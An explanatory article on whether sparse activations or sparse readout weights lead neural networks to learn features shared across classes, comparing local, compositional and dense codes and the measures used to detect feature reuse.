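# Do sparse activations make neural networks reuse features across classes?

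## The claim, and the kinds of representation it compares

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "zebra", by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit produces one number per input, called its activation, and the property of the input that makes a unit respond is called its feature. The activations of a whole layer form the network's internal representation of the input. Many different representations can lead to the same output. For example, a network could have one unit each for zebras, tigers and horses, or it could have units for stripes, hooves and paws and recognise a zebra by its combination of stripes and hooves.

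A long-standing idea holds that sparsity influences which of these arrangements a network learns. According to this idea, if only a few units can be active at a time, each needs to be useful often, so the network will learn primitive features that occur in many classes, such as stripes, and build each class out of them. This would make the network easier to explain, because a person who understood the stripes unit would already understand part of how the network represents both zebras and tigers.

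Standard image classifiers already contain some units of each kind. *Linking in Style* (2024) examined the 2,048 hidden units of one such classifier, ResNet-50, and counted a unit as relevant to a class if it changed that class's probability by more than 0.15 on average. Some units were relevant to a single class. A few were relevant to several, including dog breeds such as the Chihuahua, the Weimaraner and the pug. These shared units could represent features as simple as colour or snout length. Whether sparsity increases the proportion of shared units is an open question.

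### Sparse activity and sparse readout

Research on classifiers uses "sparse" for two different properties. Sparse activity means that only a few units are active for any one input. Researchers usually measure this with L0, the average number of active units per input. In a layer of 1,000 units with an L0 of 20, a typical image activates 20 units, and the next image may activate a different 20. Sparse readout means that most of the weights, the fixed numbers by which the network multiplies activations to compute class scores, are zero, so each class score depends on only a few features.

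A layer can have sparse activations without sparse weights, because activations change from input to input while the weights stay fixed. Suppose a layer has 20 units, two of them active on any image, and feeds 100 classes. The unit for red can still have a non-zero weight to every class, positive for the red ones and negative for the rest. If the other units do the same, all 2,000 weights are non-zero although L0 is two. Conversely, all 20 units can be active on every image while each class has non-zero weights from only two of them. *Resolution and Relevance Trade-offs in Deep Learning* (2017) imposed the two kinds of sparsity separately on the same small network, penalising connection weights in one case and hidden activity in the other. The network was a restricted Boltzmann machine, an early type of network that learns patterns without labels, with 50 hidden units.

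The wording of papers does not always make clear which property is at stake. Perhaps the closest modern statement of the claim for classifiers comes from Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning*. They want a network to solve any given task with few features, and they want tasks to share those features wherever possible. In spite of the "activations" in the title, their penalties fall on the weights of the classifier heads, the final linear layers that turn features into class scores. So the sparsity is in the readout. There are also two penalties:

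penalty = α × (average absolute size of the weights) + β × (entropy of feature use)

The α term pushes most weights to zero. The β term adds up how heavily all the tasks rely on each feature, converts the totals to proportions, and penalizes the entropy of those proportions. The entropy is low when a few features carry most of the weight, so lowering it pushes different tasks onto the same features. If a sparse readout produced sharing by itself, the β term would be unnecessary. Fumero and colleagues say that sparsity alone is enough to recover the underlying factors of the data when their number is known in advance, but not when it is unknown, as is normal with real images.

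### Ten colours and ten shapes

The claim about sparse activity is less obvious than it sounds, as a toy case shows. Suppose each picture contains a single object in one of ten colours and one of ten shapes, which makes 100 combinations.

If each picture shows one of ten shapes in one of ten colours, a local code has one unit for each of the 100 combinations. Any picture activates exactly one unit, so L0, the number of active units, is 1. A compositional code has one unit for each colour and one for each shape, or 20 in total. A red square activates the "red" and "square" units, so L0 is 2. The compositional code reuses the "red" unit in all ten combinations that include red.

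The local code is sparser than the compositional code, with fewer active units both in number and as a share of the layer (1% against 10%). A training penalty on each active unit is therefore twice as large for the compositional code. *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2019) states that no type of code is sparser than the local one. Maximizing sparsity therefore leads away from shared parts and towards conjunction units, which respond only to a combination such as "red square" and not to red or square alone.

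The compositional code needs fewer units than the local code. A layer of 50 units is too small to give each of the 100 combinations its own unit, but it can easily give one to each of the 20 colours and shapes. If the objects also come in ten sizes, the local code needs 1,000 units and the compositional code needs 30, at an L0 of 3. So for the claim to be true, it has to specify how many units the network has relative to the number of combinations in the data, as well as how few may be active. *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research* gives the general formula: with n units, a local code can represent n items, while a sparse code with a fraction p of its units active has as many patterns as there are ways of choosing np units out of n. For 20 units with two active, that is 190 patterns. The coloured shapes use 100 of them, and the other 90 pair two colours or two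 shapes, which no object in the set would produce.

The sparsity of the readout depends on what the classes are. If every combination is its own class, each class needs one feature from the local code and two from the compositional code, so the local code is again sparser. If the classes are broader, such as "anything red", each class needs ten features from the local code and one from the compositional code.

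The codes also differ in whether learning about one object carries over to another. As *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) points out, the patterns for any two items in a local code do not overlap. Whatever a network learns about red squares therefore does not carry over to other objects. In the compositional code, red squares and red circles share the red unit, so learning transfers between them, but learning about one can also disturb what the network knew about the other. The difference is clearest for a combination that never occurred in training. Unlike a network with a local code, a network with colour and shape units that was trained on red circles and blue squares already has the units for a red square. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) uses the standard term for handling new combinations of known elements, compositional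 generalisation.

### Local, compositional and dense codes

Olah's informal note *Distributed Representations* (2023) uses an example of coloured shapes from a 1989 paper by Thorpe, who had used them to show several possibilities between a "local" and a "distributed" code. Olah argues that a single line from local to distributed is misleading, because two different things change along it.

In the compositional code, each unit stands for a colour or a shape instead of a pair. A dense code gives each pair its own pattern of active and inactive units. Seven units are enough for the 100 pairs, since they allow 128 patterns. The table compares the three codes, assuming that the dense code numbers the pairs from 0 to 99 in binary.

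| Code | Units | Active units per picture | Combinations that activate each unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Compositional | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Dense | 7 | 3.2 on average | 36 to 50 |

The dense code has the most reuse if we count only combinations per unit, but none of its units represents a colour, a shape or anything else a person would name. A measure of reuse has to account for this.

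Olah compares the codes by what a later unit could pick out with a linear function, meaning a weighted sum of the units below it. The later unit can pick out red things or squares from the compositional code, but it cannot pick out most colours or shapes from the dense code. The local code is the most flexible of the three because it lets a later unit respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. No weighted sum of separate colour and shape units can do this.

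Because of that flexibility, success with a linear probe is weak evidence that a network has a shared unit for a property. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to find out whether they contain some property. A probe for "red" will succeed on the local code by adding up the ten units for red objects, although the code has no red feature.

Olah calls the dense strategy superposition. A layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a pattern spread over several units. This works when features seldom occur together, because their overlapping patterns are then rarely mixed up. Rare features in the data therefore make superposition easier, but their rarity is different from a limit on how many units may be active. Superposition competes with composition for the same space. A layer of m units can hold only m features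 that combine freely, but it can hold exponentially many in m if they never combine and a non-linear step retrieves them. A code can mix superposition and composition when there are few combinations. In one of Thorpe's codes, for example, units A and B together represent green, and units D and E together represent square.

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. Some units in vision models, for example, respond to both poetry and dice. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* treats polysemantic units as an observation and superposition as one explanation of it. Units could also be polysemantic because the network blends two features that are correlated in the data, or because it stores features along directions that do not line up with single units. Polysemantic units are common. When the language model GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000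 neurons of the older model GPT-2, only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half the variance. A polysemantic unit may well be active for many classes for unrelated reasons, so it does not support the claim about primitive features.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea that a good neural code is an economical one entered neuroscience with information theory. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) proposed that the relay stations between sense organs and brain recode messages to reduce redundancy, the fraction of a channel's capacity that its messages leave unused, while losing little information. He counted the average number of impulses per nerve fibre among the limits on capacity, so a code with fewer impulses is more economical. He connected this with the "economy of thought" that Ernst Mach and Karl Pearson had found in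 scientific concepts. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow made the principle one of five "dogmas", holding that the sensory system is organized to represent a stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. This rule, applied literally to the coloured shapes, selects the local code.

Barlow later gave up part of this position. *Redundancy reduction revisited* (Barlow, 2001) concluded that the original hypothesis had put too much emphasis on compression and on using few neurons. A compressed code typically keeps many neurons active at once, which makes learning harder. An animal needs to know how often a given input occurs, and in a dense code there is generally no neuron that is active only for that input. In a simple model, counting R different inputs reliably takes about R elements, while telling them apart takes only about log₂ R. For the coloured shapes,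 that is about 100 elements against 7. Barlow did accept overlap between inputs that the animal need not distinguish, for instance when an action learned for one is also right for the other. Most of the argument still favours codes with little overlap, including the overlap that comes from shared parts.

Arguments from energy and memory are reasons to keep most units inactive, but they don't determine what the active ones should represent either. *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) cites the large amount of energy a nerve impulse uses and Palm's 1980 result that a simple associative memory, a network that recalls a stored pattern from a partial cue, holds the most patterns when few of its units are active.

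Shared parts appeared in the experiment that made sparse coding well known. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) described small image patches as sums of basis functions, which are templates learned from the data, each multiplied by a coefficient. The program minimised the squared error of the reconstructed patch plus a weighted sparseness cost, which was higher when activity was spread over many coefficients than when the same activity was concentrated in a few. After training on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten natural scenes, most of the 192 initially random basis functions had become localised, oriented patterns similar to those that excite cells in the primary visual cortex. On artificial images composed from known components, the method recovered those components.

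Oriented edges are about as reusable as a visual feature can be, so this looks like good evidence for the claim, but it is limited because the experiment had no classes. Olshausen and Field also started from the conjecture that natural images consist of a few elements out of a large set, and 192 functions are too few to give every possible landscape patch its own template. This shortage of units may have contributed as much to the result as sparsity did. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), gave particular attention to codes with more basis functions than input dimensions, where the shortage is less severe. The 1996 experiment penalized activity, meaning the coefficients that change with each image, but not connections, so a template could have any number of non-zero weights.

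*Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) made the general case for sharing features in deep learning. A method that assigns each input to one of N clusters needs O(N) parameters to distinguish N regions of the input space. A distributed representation with the same number of parameters can distinguish up to O(2ᵏ) regions, where k is the number of active units (k = N if the code is dense). It can distinguish more regions because each parameter is used for many inputs, which need not closely resemble one another.

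Bengio and colleagues call a representation distributed if each concept activates k features and each feature helps to represent many concepts. They define a sparse representation as a distributed one in which only a few elements can vary at a time, so sparse codes share features by definition and the local code does not count as sparse. This definition may be part of why the claim seems plausible. Their review also lists "sparsity" and "shared factors across tasks" as separate entries among the general assumptions about the world that a learning system might build in, which fits the two separate penalties that Fumero and colleagues use.

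### Functions built from small parts

"Compositional sparsity", a term from the work of Tomaso Poggio and collaborators, describes the function that a network has to learn, although it sounds like a name for the claim. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function of d variables compositionally sparse if it is a composition of simpler functions that each depend on at most a small constant number of variables. The number of simpler functions must be at most polynomial in d. For example, a function of five inputs might break down into steps that each take at most three.

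Danhofer and colleagues prove that every function computable in polynomial time satisfies this condition, so it is a mild one. They use it to explain the advantage of depth. To approximate such a function to accuracy ε, a network with one hidden layer can need on the order of ε⁻ᵈ parameters, while a deep network that copies the function's structure needs on the order of dε⁻². Training may still fail to find this compact network because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn all such functions from input-output examples alone.

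In this theory, sparsity is a property of the connections between units. Convolutional image networks have it because each filter takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, so they can satisfy the definition even when every unit is active on every image.

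## How explanation size and reuse are measured

To test whether sparsity makes a network reuse features, researchers must count how many features an explanation contains and how many classes use each feature. Much of the vocabulary for the size of explanations comes from work on part-prototype models. These image classifiers learn prototypes, units that each respond to image patches resembling one typical part, such as a red beak, and classify an image according to the prototypes they find in it. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) reviews how researchers evaluate such models under twelve headings that all begin with "Co", including compactness, the size of the explanation.

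### Local and global explanation size

Local explanation size is the number of features needed to explain one decision, and global explanation size is the number needed to explain the whole model. ProtoTree, for example, arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. The whole tree is the global explanation, and the path that one image takes through it is the local explanation. The local explanation of a part-prototype model is always a subset of the global one.

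In a classifier that ends in a linear layer, a feature contributes to a class score only if its activation and its weight for that class are both non-zero. The local explanation of that score therefore contains at most L0 features, and at most as many as are connected to the class. Either sparse activations or sparse weights are enough to keep the local explanation small. L0 does not limit the size of the global explanation, because different images can activate different features.

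Papers on classifiers with a sparse readout usually report the number of features with a non-zero weight to a class (features per class) and the number of features that at least one class uses (total features).

Local and global explanation size can favour different codes. With the 100 coloured shapes as classes, the local code has the smaller local explanation (one feature against two), but the compositional code has the smaller global one (20 features against 100). Counting connections instead of features favours the local code again, because it has 100 non-zero weights and the compositional code has 200. Which model is "easier to explain" therefore depends partly on what the researcher counts.

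A count also doesn't show whether the features are distinct. ProtoPNet, an early part-prototype model, has over 200 prototypes that are identical or look alike, so its total overstates how much there is to learn about it. The best size also depends on the purpose. Nauta and Seifert mention a user study in which Kim and colleagues showed participants only the last two prototypes on each ProtoTree path to reduce mental workload.

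### The limit of five features

Several classifier papers aim for about five features per class. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) justifies this by citing the psychologist George Miller for the claim that people can consider 7 ± 2 things at once, which puts five at the lower end of the range. The paper's classifier, also called QPM, typically gives each class exactly five features from a shared pool of 50.

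This is a weak basis for the number. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) discusses the span of absolute judgment, which is how many levels of a quality such as loudness a person can reliably tell apart, and the span of immediate memory, which is how many items a person can repeat after one presentation. Someone reading an explanation of an image classifier does neither, because the features can stay on the screen. Miller also emphasised that people stretch the limit by recoding items into larger chunks. A birdwatcher might see a hooked beak and talons as one chunk, while a beginner sees two features. Miller even suspected that the recurrence of the number seven was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

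Later researchers have argued for smaller numbers. A 2004 paper on expert memory by Gobet and Clarkson, included in the reading list of Virtual Labs' *George Miller Experiment*, is subtitled "Evidence for the magical number four... or is it two?" Five may still be a sensible choice for a classifier, but the evidence would have to come from people using explanations.

### Classes per feature

The average amount of reuse in a sparse readout follows from three numbers:

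classes per feature = classes × features per class ÷ total features

A model with 200 classes and five features per class has 1,000 connections between features and classes. If the model has 50 features, each serves 20 classes on average. If it has 1,000 features, each serves one on average. The local explanation size is five in both cases, so it cannot show reuse by itself.

Norrenbrock and colleagues similarly argue that reducing only the number of features per class during training leads to class-specific features, so they also reduce the total number of features to well below the number of classes. With 50 features, there are still about 2.1 million different sets of five, far more than the 200 needed to give each of 200 classes its own set.

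In a classifier of this kind, the designer sets the average reuse. With 200 classes, five features per class and 50 features in total, each feature is used by 20 classes on average, whatever the network learns. These choices leave open what the features respond to.

The same average can also come from a very uneven distribution. If three of the 50 features are used by all 200 classes, they account for 600 of the 1,000 connections, and the other 47 features average between eight and nine classes each. The overall average is still 20 classes per feature, but the three most widely reused features don't help tell the classes apart.

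### Measures based on class labels

Counting connections does not work for a dense readout, in which every feature has a weight to every class. Researchers then look at the classes on which a unit is active. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, did this for a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active units called latents. Its input was the activations of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They measured how evenly a latent's activity is spread over classes with its class entropy:

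p(c) = total activation on images of class c ÷ total activation on images of all classes

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the classes

H is zero if all the activity falls on one class and log n if it falls equally on n classes. With natural logarithms, e^H can serve as an effective number of classes. For example, activity spread equally over 20 classes gives an H of about 3.0, and e^H is 20. Lim and colleagues compute the entropy only from the images that activate a latent most strongly, so a latent that responds strongly to one class and weakly to many others can look class-specific.

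The Class-Independence score in the QPM paper measures something similar for a whole set of features:

τ = 1 − (1/F) Σ_d max_c [ Σ_{j in c} (f_jd − m_d) ÷ Σ_j (f_jd − m_d) ]

Here F is the number of features, f_jd is the activation of feature d on image j, and m_d is the feature's lowest activation on any image. For each feature, the formula subtracts m_d from every activation, adds up the results and finds the largest share of the sum that comes from a single class. It then averages these shares over the features and subtracts the average from one.

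A set of features that each respond to a single class scores 0. The score is 0.5 if each feature's activity is spread evenly over two classes, 0.95 for 20 classes, and 0.995 for 200. The score therefore separates class detectors from other features well, but barely distinguishes a feature shared by 20 species from one active on all 200. An ordinary ResNet-50 with a dense readout scores 98.0% on photographs of 200 bird species, slightly higher than QPM, so a high score is not evidence that a network has learned shared parts. The subtraction can also raise the score artificially. One image with an unusually low activation raises the values for all other images by the same amount, which makes the feature's activity look more evenly spread.

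Jaccard overlap compares two classes instead of describing one unit. If A and B are the sets of features that two classes use, then

J(A, B) = number of features in both sets ÷ number of features in at least one set

In one QPM, Rottweilers and Dobermans share four features, and each breed has its own feature for the head. Dividing the four shared features by the six total features gives an overlap of 0.67. Overlap ranges from 0 for sets with no shared features to 1 for identical sets. For networks without a sparse readout, researchers can instead include a feature in a class's set if it is active on images of that class.

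### DCI, for data with known factors

None of these measures can determine whether a unit stands for a colour, a shape or a mixture of both. DCI can help, but only on data where researchers know the factors behind each image, as they do with computer-generated pictures. The letters stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. As Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, explain, the researcher first trains a predictor that estimates each factor from the units' activations. The researcher then records R_ij, the relative importance of unit i for predicting factor j, scaled so that the values for each factor add up to one. With K factors and L units, the definitions are:

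P_ij = R_ij ÷ Σ_k R_ik

disentanglement of unit i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij

completeness of factor j = 1 + Σ_i R_ij log_L R_ij

A unit's disentanglement is 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall disentanglement score gives more weight to units that matter more for the predictions. A factor's completeness is 1 if only one unit contributes to predicting it and 0 if all units contribute equally. Informativeness is 1 minus the prediction error.

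Disentanglement can distinguish two codes that are hard to compare by size alone. For the coloured shapes, with colour and shape as the two factors, each unit of the compositional code matters for one factor, so the score is 1. In the local code, the "red square" unit matters equally for both, so the score is 0. But the score depends on how the researcher lists the factors. With 20 yes-or-no factors, such as "is it red?" and "is it square?", the "red square" unit matters for two of the 20, and the local code's score rises to about 0.77 even though the code is the same.

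*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects to using entropy here. A unit that reflects one factor well and all the others equally poorly should get a high score, but its many small contributions add up to a large entropy, which lowers the score. For example, a unit with 55% of its importance on one of ten factors and 5% on each of the other nine has a disentanglement of only 0.27, even though it matters eleven times as much for its main factor as for any other.

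Scores can also be too high. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested DCI on artificial codes they had built, so they knew the right answer in advance. For a code whose units mixed the factors, disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 with ten. Sparse autoencoders often have very many latents. The one Lim and colleagues trained had 49,152, or 64 for every dimension of the layer it reconstructed. A comparison between a small dense layer and a large sparse one could therefore favour the sparse one only because it is larger.

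### Three reasons why a unit may serve many classes

A unit that is active for many of 200 bird species may detect a part that these species share, such as a red beak. It may instead be polysemantic, responding to red beaks in some species and to reeds in the background in others. Or it may be active on almost every image, regardless of content. All three would raise class entropy and Class-Independence, but only the first supports the claim that sparsity leads to reusable features.

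A small explanation can still contain polysemantic units. Nauta and Seifert give the example of a classifier that detects whether an image contains "a sun or a dog". It could use a single prototype that responds to both, which would be as compact as possible but harder to understand than two separate prototypes.

The simplest check is to inspect the images or patches that activate the unit. If the dataset has labels for parts, researchers can calculate purity, the share of a prototype's most similar patches that show the same part. In an intruder test, they show people several patches that activate a unit and one that does not, and ask them to find the odd one out. Participants in one such experiment by Ghorbani and colleagues were right 97% to 99% of the time. Nauta and Seifert suspect that the task was too easy and suggest including patches that activate the unit less strongly. This would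 also help detect polysemantic units whose second meaning appears only at lower activations.

Units shared by many classes are harder to inspect. For example, the prototypes near the top of a ProtoTree can be difficult to interpret because many classes use them. This complicates the argument that sharing makes a network easier to explain.

Researchers can also look at which classes activate a latent. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compares these classes with the groups in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings that places dog breeds under "dog". A good match is evidence that the classes are not an arbitrary mixture, but a poor match is weaker evidence that they are, because a latent that detects stripes would respond to zebras and tigers without matching any WordNet group.

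How often a unit is active helps identify units that are always on, but Lim and colleagues note that a frequently active latent may represent a common concept or be uninterpretable noise. Among their interpretable latents, high class entropy was associated with a shared image style, which is a reusable property but not a part.

Ablation tests whether a network uses a unit by setting the unit's activation to zero and measuring what changes. If a unit adds about the same amount to every class score, removing it will change few decisions. Removing a unit for red beaks should mainly affect species with red beaks. Removing a unit can affect several classes either because they share the part it detects or because the unit is polysemantic, meaning it responds to unrelated features. Telling these cases apart also requires inspecting what activates the unit.

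The most direct check for a primitive feature is compositional generalisation. A unit for red should respond to a red square even if the training data contained none, and stay inactive on a blue square. A unit that has only learned a list of particular red objects would not be expected to respond to the red square, and a unit that is always active would also respond to the blue one. Lim and colleagues ran a looser version of this test. They trained their sparse autoencoder on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that a latent responded to the same concept in other datasets that contained it.

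A size-matched null model shows how much overlap to expect by chance, by replacing the observed feature sets with random sets of the same sizes. Two random sets of five features out of 50 have an expected Jaccard overlap of about 0.06, so the 0.67 for Rottweilers and Dobermans is far above chance. Two random sets of 45 out of 50 must share at least 40 features, which gives an overlap of at least 0.8 without any meaningful sharing. For measures that use known factors, Joshi and colleagues recommend a similar baseline, calculated by first applying the measure to random numbers. One common measure, which matches each factor to its most correlated unit, gave 0.83 for pure noise when there were half as many units as samples.

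### An example: messages between vision-language agents

*Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (Wu and Zhu, 2026) shows why a null model is needed. It studies two models that process both images and text and send each other arrays of numbers instead of written messages. Each message has 1,026 positions with 512 numbers per position. Wu and Zhu trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 latents on these messages, allowing 16 active latents per position. They recorded which latents were active in nine benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science, medicine and programming. The benchmarks take the place of classes here.

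Only 50 of the 4,096 latents were ever active. The top ten appeared in all nine tasks, and the mean Jaccard overlap across the 36 pairs of tasks was 0.906. Wu and Zhu warn that saturation may have inflated the overlap, so it may not show that very different tasks reuse a small vocabulary of features. Each task's set combines the active latents from up to 1,800 messages. With only 50 latents ever active, nearly all of them may end up in every set.

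A rough calculation supports their caution. If each task used 47 of the 50 latents, chosen at random, the expected overlap would be about 0.89, and with 48 it would be about 0.92. The observed overlap of 0.906 falls between these values. The overlaps also don't track the similarity of the tasks very closely. The highest, 0.922, is between a school mathematics test and a programming test, while the easy and difficult versions of the same science test have an overlap of 0.913.

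The number of messages per task does not fully explain the differences in overlap. The 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition, each contributed only 90 messages. The 2024 edition has the lowest overlap with every other task. This is expected from saturation, since fewer messages leave more latents unseen. But the 2025 edition's overlaps with the other tasks are mostly in line with those of the larger benchmarks.

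It is also unclear why only 50 latents are active. When Wu and Zhu varied the autoencoder's size from 64 to 4,096 latents, the number of active ones stayed between 48 and 50. They consider three explanations besides a compact shared code: the messages may vary along only a few dimensions, many positions may repeat the same content, or the autoencoder may not have learned to use the other latents. The second is plausible because the meaningful content is concentrated in 18 of the 1,026 positions. To test whether the tasks share meaningful features, they call for size-matched null models and an overlap measure that accounts for how often each latent is active.

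In an ablation, Wu and Zhu zeroed all the latents at the position that carries the "style" of the message. This increased the reconstruction error 28-fold, so these latents matter for rebuilding the message. Wu and Zhu did not measure the effect on the receiving model's answers, so it is still unknown whether any task depends on these latents.

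## Theory: when a sparsity cost favours shared parts

Researchers who want sparse activity usually add a penalty to the training objective that grows with the activity of the units. Common penalties are L0 and L1, which is the sum of the absolute values of the activations. L1 is easier to train with because it changes gradually, while L0 changes by one whenever a unit switches on or off. For the coloured shapes, the local code has the lower L0, but this doesn't determine which code has the lower L1.

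### The cost of a red square

Suppose a picture of a red square is the sum of two vectors, one for "red" and one for "square", at right angles and each of length one. Each unit also has a vector of length one, and the network rebuilds the picture by multiplying each unit's vector by its activation and adding up the results. If the units' vectors could be any length, the network could lower L1 without changing the rebuilt picture by making the vectors longer and the activations smaller.

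If red and square have separate units, each unit has an activation of 1. A single conjunction unit can rebuild the same picture if its vector points halfway between "red" and "square". The sum of the "red" and "square" vectors has length √2, so the conjunction unit needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41.

| Cost | Two part units | One conjunction unit |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | 2 | 1.41 |
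| Sum of squared activations | 2 | 2 |

L0 and L1 are both lower for the conjunction unit than for the separate part units, and the difference grows with the number of parts. For an object with nine such parts, L0 and L1 are both 9 with nine part units, while with one conjunction unit L0 is 1 and L1 is 3. The sum of squared activations, which some researchers use as a measure of energy, is the same for both codes.

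So L1, like L0, pushes a network away from shared parts whenever the network has a spare unit to represent the combination. If sparse networks do learn shared parts, the cause must be something that accompanies the penalty, such as a shortage of units.

### When units are scarce

In a layer of 50 units, 20 part units can represent every picture at an L0 of 2, which leaves 30 units over. Using these for the 30 commonest pairs lowers the penalty, because a picture of one of those pairs then needs only one active unit:

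mean L0 = 2 − share of the data that the 30 pairs cover

If all pairs are equally common, the 30 pairs cover 30% of the data and the mean L0 is 1.7. Real data are usually less even. If the frequency of a pair is inversely proportional to its rank, so that the second most common pair occurs half as often as the most common one, the 30 most common pairs cover 77% of the data and the mean L0 is 1.23. L1 also falls, by about 0.59 times the share of the data covered.

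This layer has shared parts, but each part unit is active for an average of seven combinations, instead of ten as in the 20-unit code, and these are the rarer ones. The unit for red, for example, is inactive for red squares if they are one of the 30 common pairs.

Mean L0 can fall further if some parts have no units of their own. Suppose the layer has no units for three of the colours and uses 30 pair units for everything in those colours. It then needs only 17 part units, which leaves three units for three more pairs. Now 33 pairs have an L0 of 1, and if all pairs are equally common, the mean falls from 1.70 to 1.67.

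Minimising L0 does not guarantee the compositional code, even in a layer of 20 units. Ten units could each represent a circle in one of the ten colours, and nine more could each replace the circle with another shape, for example by subtracting "circle" and adding "square". This code needs only 19 units, and its mean L0 is 1.9, compared with 2 for the compositional code, because coloured circles need only one active unit. But its mean L1 is about 2.7, which is higher than the compositional code's.

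The assumption that hidden units are scarce is also questionable for real classifiers. A ResNet-50 trained on 200 bird species has 2,048 hidden units, or about ten per species. Bird parts mostly occur in the combinations found in real species, so the number of common combinations is closer to the number of species than to the number of possible combinations. A network with a sparsity penalty could therefore have a separate conjunction unit for each common combination.

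### Description length

A penalty that also counts the units themselves can reverse the result. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) propose choosing between sparse autoencoders by description length, the number of bits a sender must transmit for a receiver to rebuild the data to a given accuracy. They call the autoencoder with the shortest description an MDL-SAE, for "minimal description length".

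For each input, the sender has to specify which units are active and how strongly. This takes approximately

bits per input ≈ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where D is the number of units and B is the number of bits per activation. Identifying one unit out of D takes log₂ D bits. The formula gives an upper bound, since a more efficient message could use short labels for common units.

With B = 8, the local code for the coloured shapes takes 1 × (8 + log₂ 100), or 14.6 bits per picture. The compositional code takes 2 × (8 + log₂ 20), or 24.6 bits. The local code is 10 bits shorter per picture, so this formula alone does not favour shared parts either.

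But the receiver also needs the dictionary, which lists each unit's vector. Ayonrinde and colleagues include the dictionary in their definition of description length but omit it from the formula, because its size is fixed while the activations take more bits as the data grows. The calculation below extends their formula to include it. If each vector has 50 dimensions of 8 bits each, it takes 400 bits. The local code's dictionary then takes 40,000 bits, 32,000 more than the compositional code's 8,000. The local code uses 10 fewer bits per picture for activations, so the compositional code has the shorter total description for fewer than 3,200 pictures, and the local code for more.

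The break-even point depends on how the bits for activations are counted. In this example a unit is always either off or at the same strength, so 8 bits per activation is more than needed. Ayonrinde and colleagues also give a more exact measure, the entropy of each unit's activity, summed over the units. By this measure the local code takes 8.1 bits per picture and the compositional code 9.4, which moves the break-even point to about 24,600 pictures.

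Adding attributes raises the break-even number of pictures much further. With the original formula, it rises from 3,200 to about 18,700 when ten sizes are added as a third attribute, and to about 124,500 with a fourth attribute of ten values. Each new attribute makes the local dictionary ten times as large but adds only about 11 bits to the local code's saving per picture. If objects vary in many ways and the data are limited, the compositional code therefore has a much shorter description.

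This is probably the best theoretical argument for shared parts, but it concerns description length rather than sparsity. The L0 and L1 penalties have no term for the number of units. In ordinary sparse training, only the layer size, which the researcher chooses in advance, limits the dictionary.

### Combinations that are missing from the data

Missing combinations favour the local code during training. If only 50 of the 100 pairs occur in the training pictures, a layer of 50 units can give each of them its own unit. The L0 is then 1, which is the lowest possible penalty, even though no parts are shared.

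The local code is at a disadvantage when a picture contains a new pair. Suppose the training pictures contained no red squares. The compositional code describes the first red square in 24.6 bits, the same as any other picture. The local code needs a new unit, which adds 400 bits to the dictionary. If activations may be negative, it can avoid adding a unit by summing "red circle" and "blue square" and subtracting "blue circle", but this makes three units active (L0 = 3).

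A sparsity penalty depends only on the training pictures, so this later cost does not affect it. A researcher can account for the later cost by testing on held-out combinations, or by choosing a model based on how briefly it describes future data. New combinations are normal when there are many attributes. For example, four attributes with ten values each allow 10,000 combinations, and a training set of 5,000 pictures contains at most half of them.

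### Correlated parts and general categories

Whether a conjunction unit shortens the description also depends on how often its parts occur together. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two yes-or-no features, A and B. An autoencoder can learn one latent for each, or three latents that are never active together: "A without B", "B without A" and "A and B". The version with three latents has the lower L0 if A and B ever occur together, because one latent then replaces two. But its description is shorter only if A and B are sufficiently correlated.

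For example, suppose A and B each occur in 10% of inputs. If they are independent, they occur together in 1% of inputs. By the entropy measure, two latents take 0.938 bits per input and three, including one for the conjunction, take 0.954, so separate parts are slightly better. If A and B occur together in 5% of inputs, three latents take only 0.859 bits. The conjunction latent becomes worthwhile when A and B occur together in about 2.5% of inputs, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.16. This threshold is low for real objects, and beaks and feathers would very likely exceed it in a varied collection of animal photographs.

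General categories raise a similar problem. Every bird is an animal, so a latent for "animal" should be active on all birds. But L0 is lower if one latent represents birds and another represents animals that are not birds, because then only one is active at a time. If 20% of inputs show animals and 5% show birds, the average L0 of these latents is 0.20, compared with 0.25 if "animal" is also active on birds. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the shared "animal" latent gives the shorter description if the message encodes the bird latent only when "animal" is active. In this example, the description takes 0.884 bits, compared with 0.896 for the separate latents.

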